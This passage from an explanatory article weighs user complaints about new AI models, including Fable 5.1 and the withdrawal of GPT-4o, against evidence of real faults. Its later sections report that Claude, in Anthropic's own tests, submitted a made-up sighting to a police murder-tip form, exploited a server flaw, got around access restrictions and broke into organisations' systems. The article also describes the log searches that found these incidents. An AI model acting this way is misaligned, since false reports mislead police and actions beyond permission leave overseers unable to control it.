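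Some of the other complaints were about the company's decisions. One user objected that Anthropic had removed the display of Claude's reasoning, which they had used to check whether their prompts were working. Another contrasted Anthropic's estimate that Fable 5.1 would cost 25% less than Fable 5 with figures from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, which put the cost per task about 15% higher. Both figures could be right if the 25% referred to the price per token and the new model used about 53% more tokens per task. That would be a reasonable complaint about advertising, but it would not show that the model had misbehaved.

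Many complaints in the week of a launch are weak evidence of a decline, because popular products attract them whether or not the new version is worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that one release in five makes a model worse at programming, and that angry threads follow 90% of those releases and 80% of the others. Seeing an angry thread then raises the probability of a real decline only from 20% to 22%. If comparisons of logs from the old and new versions show a drop after 60% of the bad releases and 5% of the others, seeing a drop raises the probability from 20% to 75%.

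The collection was also selective. The AI Downside, a site devoted to documenting AI's failings, quoted only comments its writers could open and read in full, which excluded the Reddit and X threads they could not reach. It did include people who disagreed, one of whom called Fable "the most powerful programming model", and it warned that launch-week threads overrepresent annoyed users.

It remains unverified whether Anthropic or Google answered any of these complaints. Silence in the first days would have meant little, because Anthropic took about five weeks to acknowledge the faults in Claude that users noticed in August 2025, and about seven weeks to confirm those of March 2026. Those confirmations give more reason to take the new complaints seriously, but some users may simply dislike a new model that has no fault.

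### Protests over the withdrawal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model and removed the older model from the menu. Users protested in large numbers, many because they missed GPT-4o's warmth, and within a day Altman promised to let paying subscribers use it again. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February. Users protested again, under the slogan "keep 4o", but OpenAI withdrew the model as planned.

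OpenAI justified the decision by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. More than 800 million people used ChatGPT each week, so that share could have meant several hundred thousand people. The figure also understates the model's popularity among those who could choose it, because OpenAI had restricted it to paying customers, a small minority of users.

A model misbehaves only when it departs from what its developer intends. OpenAI had meant GPT-5 to flatter people less, so users who found it less warm had lost something they preferred, but neither GPT-5 nor GPT-4o had malfunctioned. GPT-4o's history makes this distinction awkward. People had complained when an update made it more sycophantic, and OpenAI rolled the update back in April 2025 for that reason. The restored version was still sycophantic, according to The New York Times, and people complained again when OpenAI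 reduced the same trait in GPT-5.

Complaint counts cannot show whether a new model is faulty or users just preferred the old one. In both cases, negative posts increase just after an update, and users write that the model has got worse and ask for the old one back, which would satisfy them either way. The launch of GPT-5 drew both kinds of complaint at once. The new system automatically switched between a quick model and one that reasoned for longer, and Altman said that the switching had been broken for part of the first day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". A user who posted that evening that ChatGPT had become cold and stupid could have been describing both an intended change and a real fault.

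In *Chatbot attachment issues*, Boles (2026) reports on a study that measured such reactions. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates: the launch of GPT-5 and a February 2023 update to the companionship app Replika. The Replika update abruptly removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. It also affected adult subscribers outside Italy, some of whom took the change as a romantic rejection.

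The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". About 20% of the Replika posts expressing this kind of loss, and 15% of the ChatGPT ones, also mentioned mental health, in terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

The researchers classified language and did not examine anyone, so these figures are not rates of illness. Reddit users are also more likely than others to be heavy users. The study cannot show why Replika users reacted more strongly. The difference is consistent with the app's focus on intimate relationships, but Replika's company also made its change abruptly, while OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance. The study's 30 days include the launch-day fault, so part of the rise for ChatGPT may have come from people who were annoyed by bad answers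 and had no attachment to GPT-4o. The posts about loss are therefore better evidence of grief than the overall rise in negative posts.

An intended change can still hurt people. De Freitas told Boles that attachment to a chatbot is "not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient, but that it exposes them to harm from the company's decisions. Companies sometimes reverse such decisions. Replika's owner restored erotic roleplay in March 2023 for people who had joined before the change, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for six months. Both changes were intended, so the companies had to decide how much weight to give the wishes of a devoted minority rather than find a bug. The number of complaints is useful evidence for that decision because it shows how many people mind.

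### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. It invented a sighting, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a real street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch.

This happened in Anthropic's own test, not at a customer's request. The company had set Claude to think up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the company's description of the instructions. They barred Claude from buying things, signing in or opening accounts, and from giving personal data or submitting "anything destructive", but they did not rule out submitting forms.

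The police were the only outsiders who might have noticed, but their system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Claude had left the name and contact fields blank. Even if a detective had read the tip, it would have looked like a vague message from an anonymous member of the public, with nothing in its wording to suggest that a machine wrote it. The detective might have dismissed it or followed it up, but would very likely not have reported a fault in Claude.

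Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, while reviewing records of old tests, and told the police on 7 October. Officers then found the tip in their own records, confirming the company's account. The police called "the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The full delay was 81 days, with 72 before Anthropic knew what Claude had done and nine more before it told the police. Anthropic said it had notified the police as soon as its technical review was complete. But Novaknown points out that the company had shut down the test on the day it found the tip, so it already knew enough to act.

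Anthropic made the incident public on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which also described other cases in which Claude had exploited a flaw in a server, submitted sensitive forms, or got around restrictions on data and web access. In one group of tests, Claude was supposed to fill in forms and stop before the last step, but several times it submitted them because it expected another confirmation page. The New York Times, as cited by Novaknown, reported that Claude had sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, which processed none of them.

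Anthropic attributed most of these cases to "persistence". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the company defining this as working around a restriction instead of stopping when a task cannot be completed as given. That explanation fits the false tip poorly, because the instructions had left Claude free to submit forms. Anthropic also said that Claude seemed to be producing example content for its task, which is more convincing. It would mean that Claude treated a real police form as material for an exercise.

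The persistence Anthropic described resembles jorl17's complaint a month earlier that Fable 5.1 published work without permission. It does not confirm that complaint, because Anthropic was reporting on its own tests and internal use and gave no rate for customers' sessions.

Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". That was true in Philadelphia, but because the police spam filter stopped the tip, not because of anything Anthropic did. ABC News reports that officials did not explain why the filter caught it, so it is unclear whether the filter would catch a similar tip.

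The review that uncovered the tip had begun with more serious incidents, in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic found three of these in July by searching about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of records, and that staff noticed the omission only in August, while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. Those records contained a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January.

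The company then widened the search to about 481 million records. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million records, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those, a task that would have taken one person working full time about 77 years at one record a minute. The search found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity".

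Anthropic published that result on 9 September, when the false tip was more than seven weeks old and still undiscovered. The two findings are consistent because Anthropic considers the tip much less severe than a break-in. The search may not have included that test, or Claude may have read the record and judged it too minor to report. Users who are upset by an answer will complain without being asked, but a company searching its own records finds only what it has decided to look for. Anthropic had left the tests it considered lower-risk until last.
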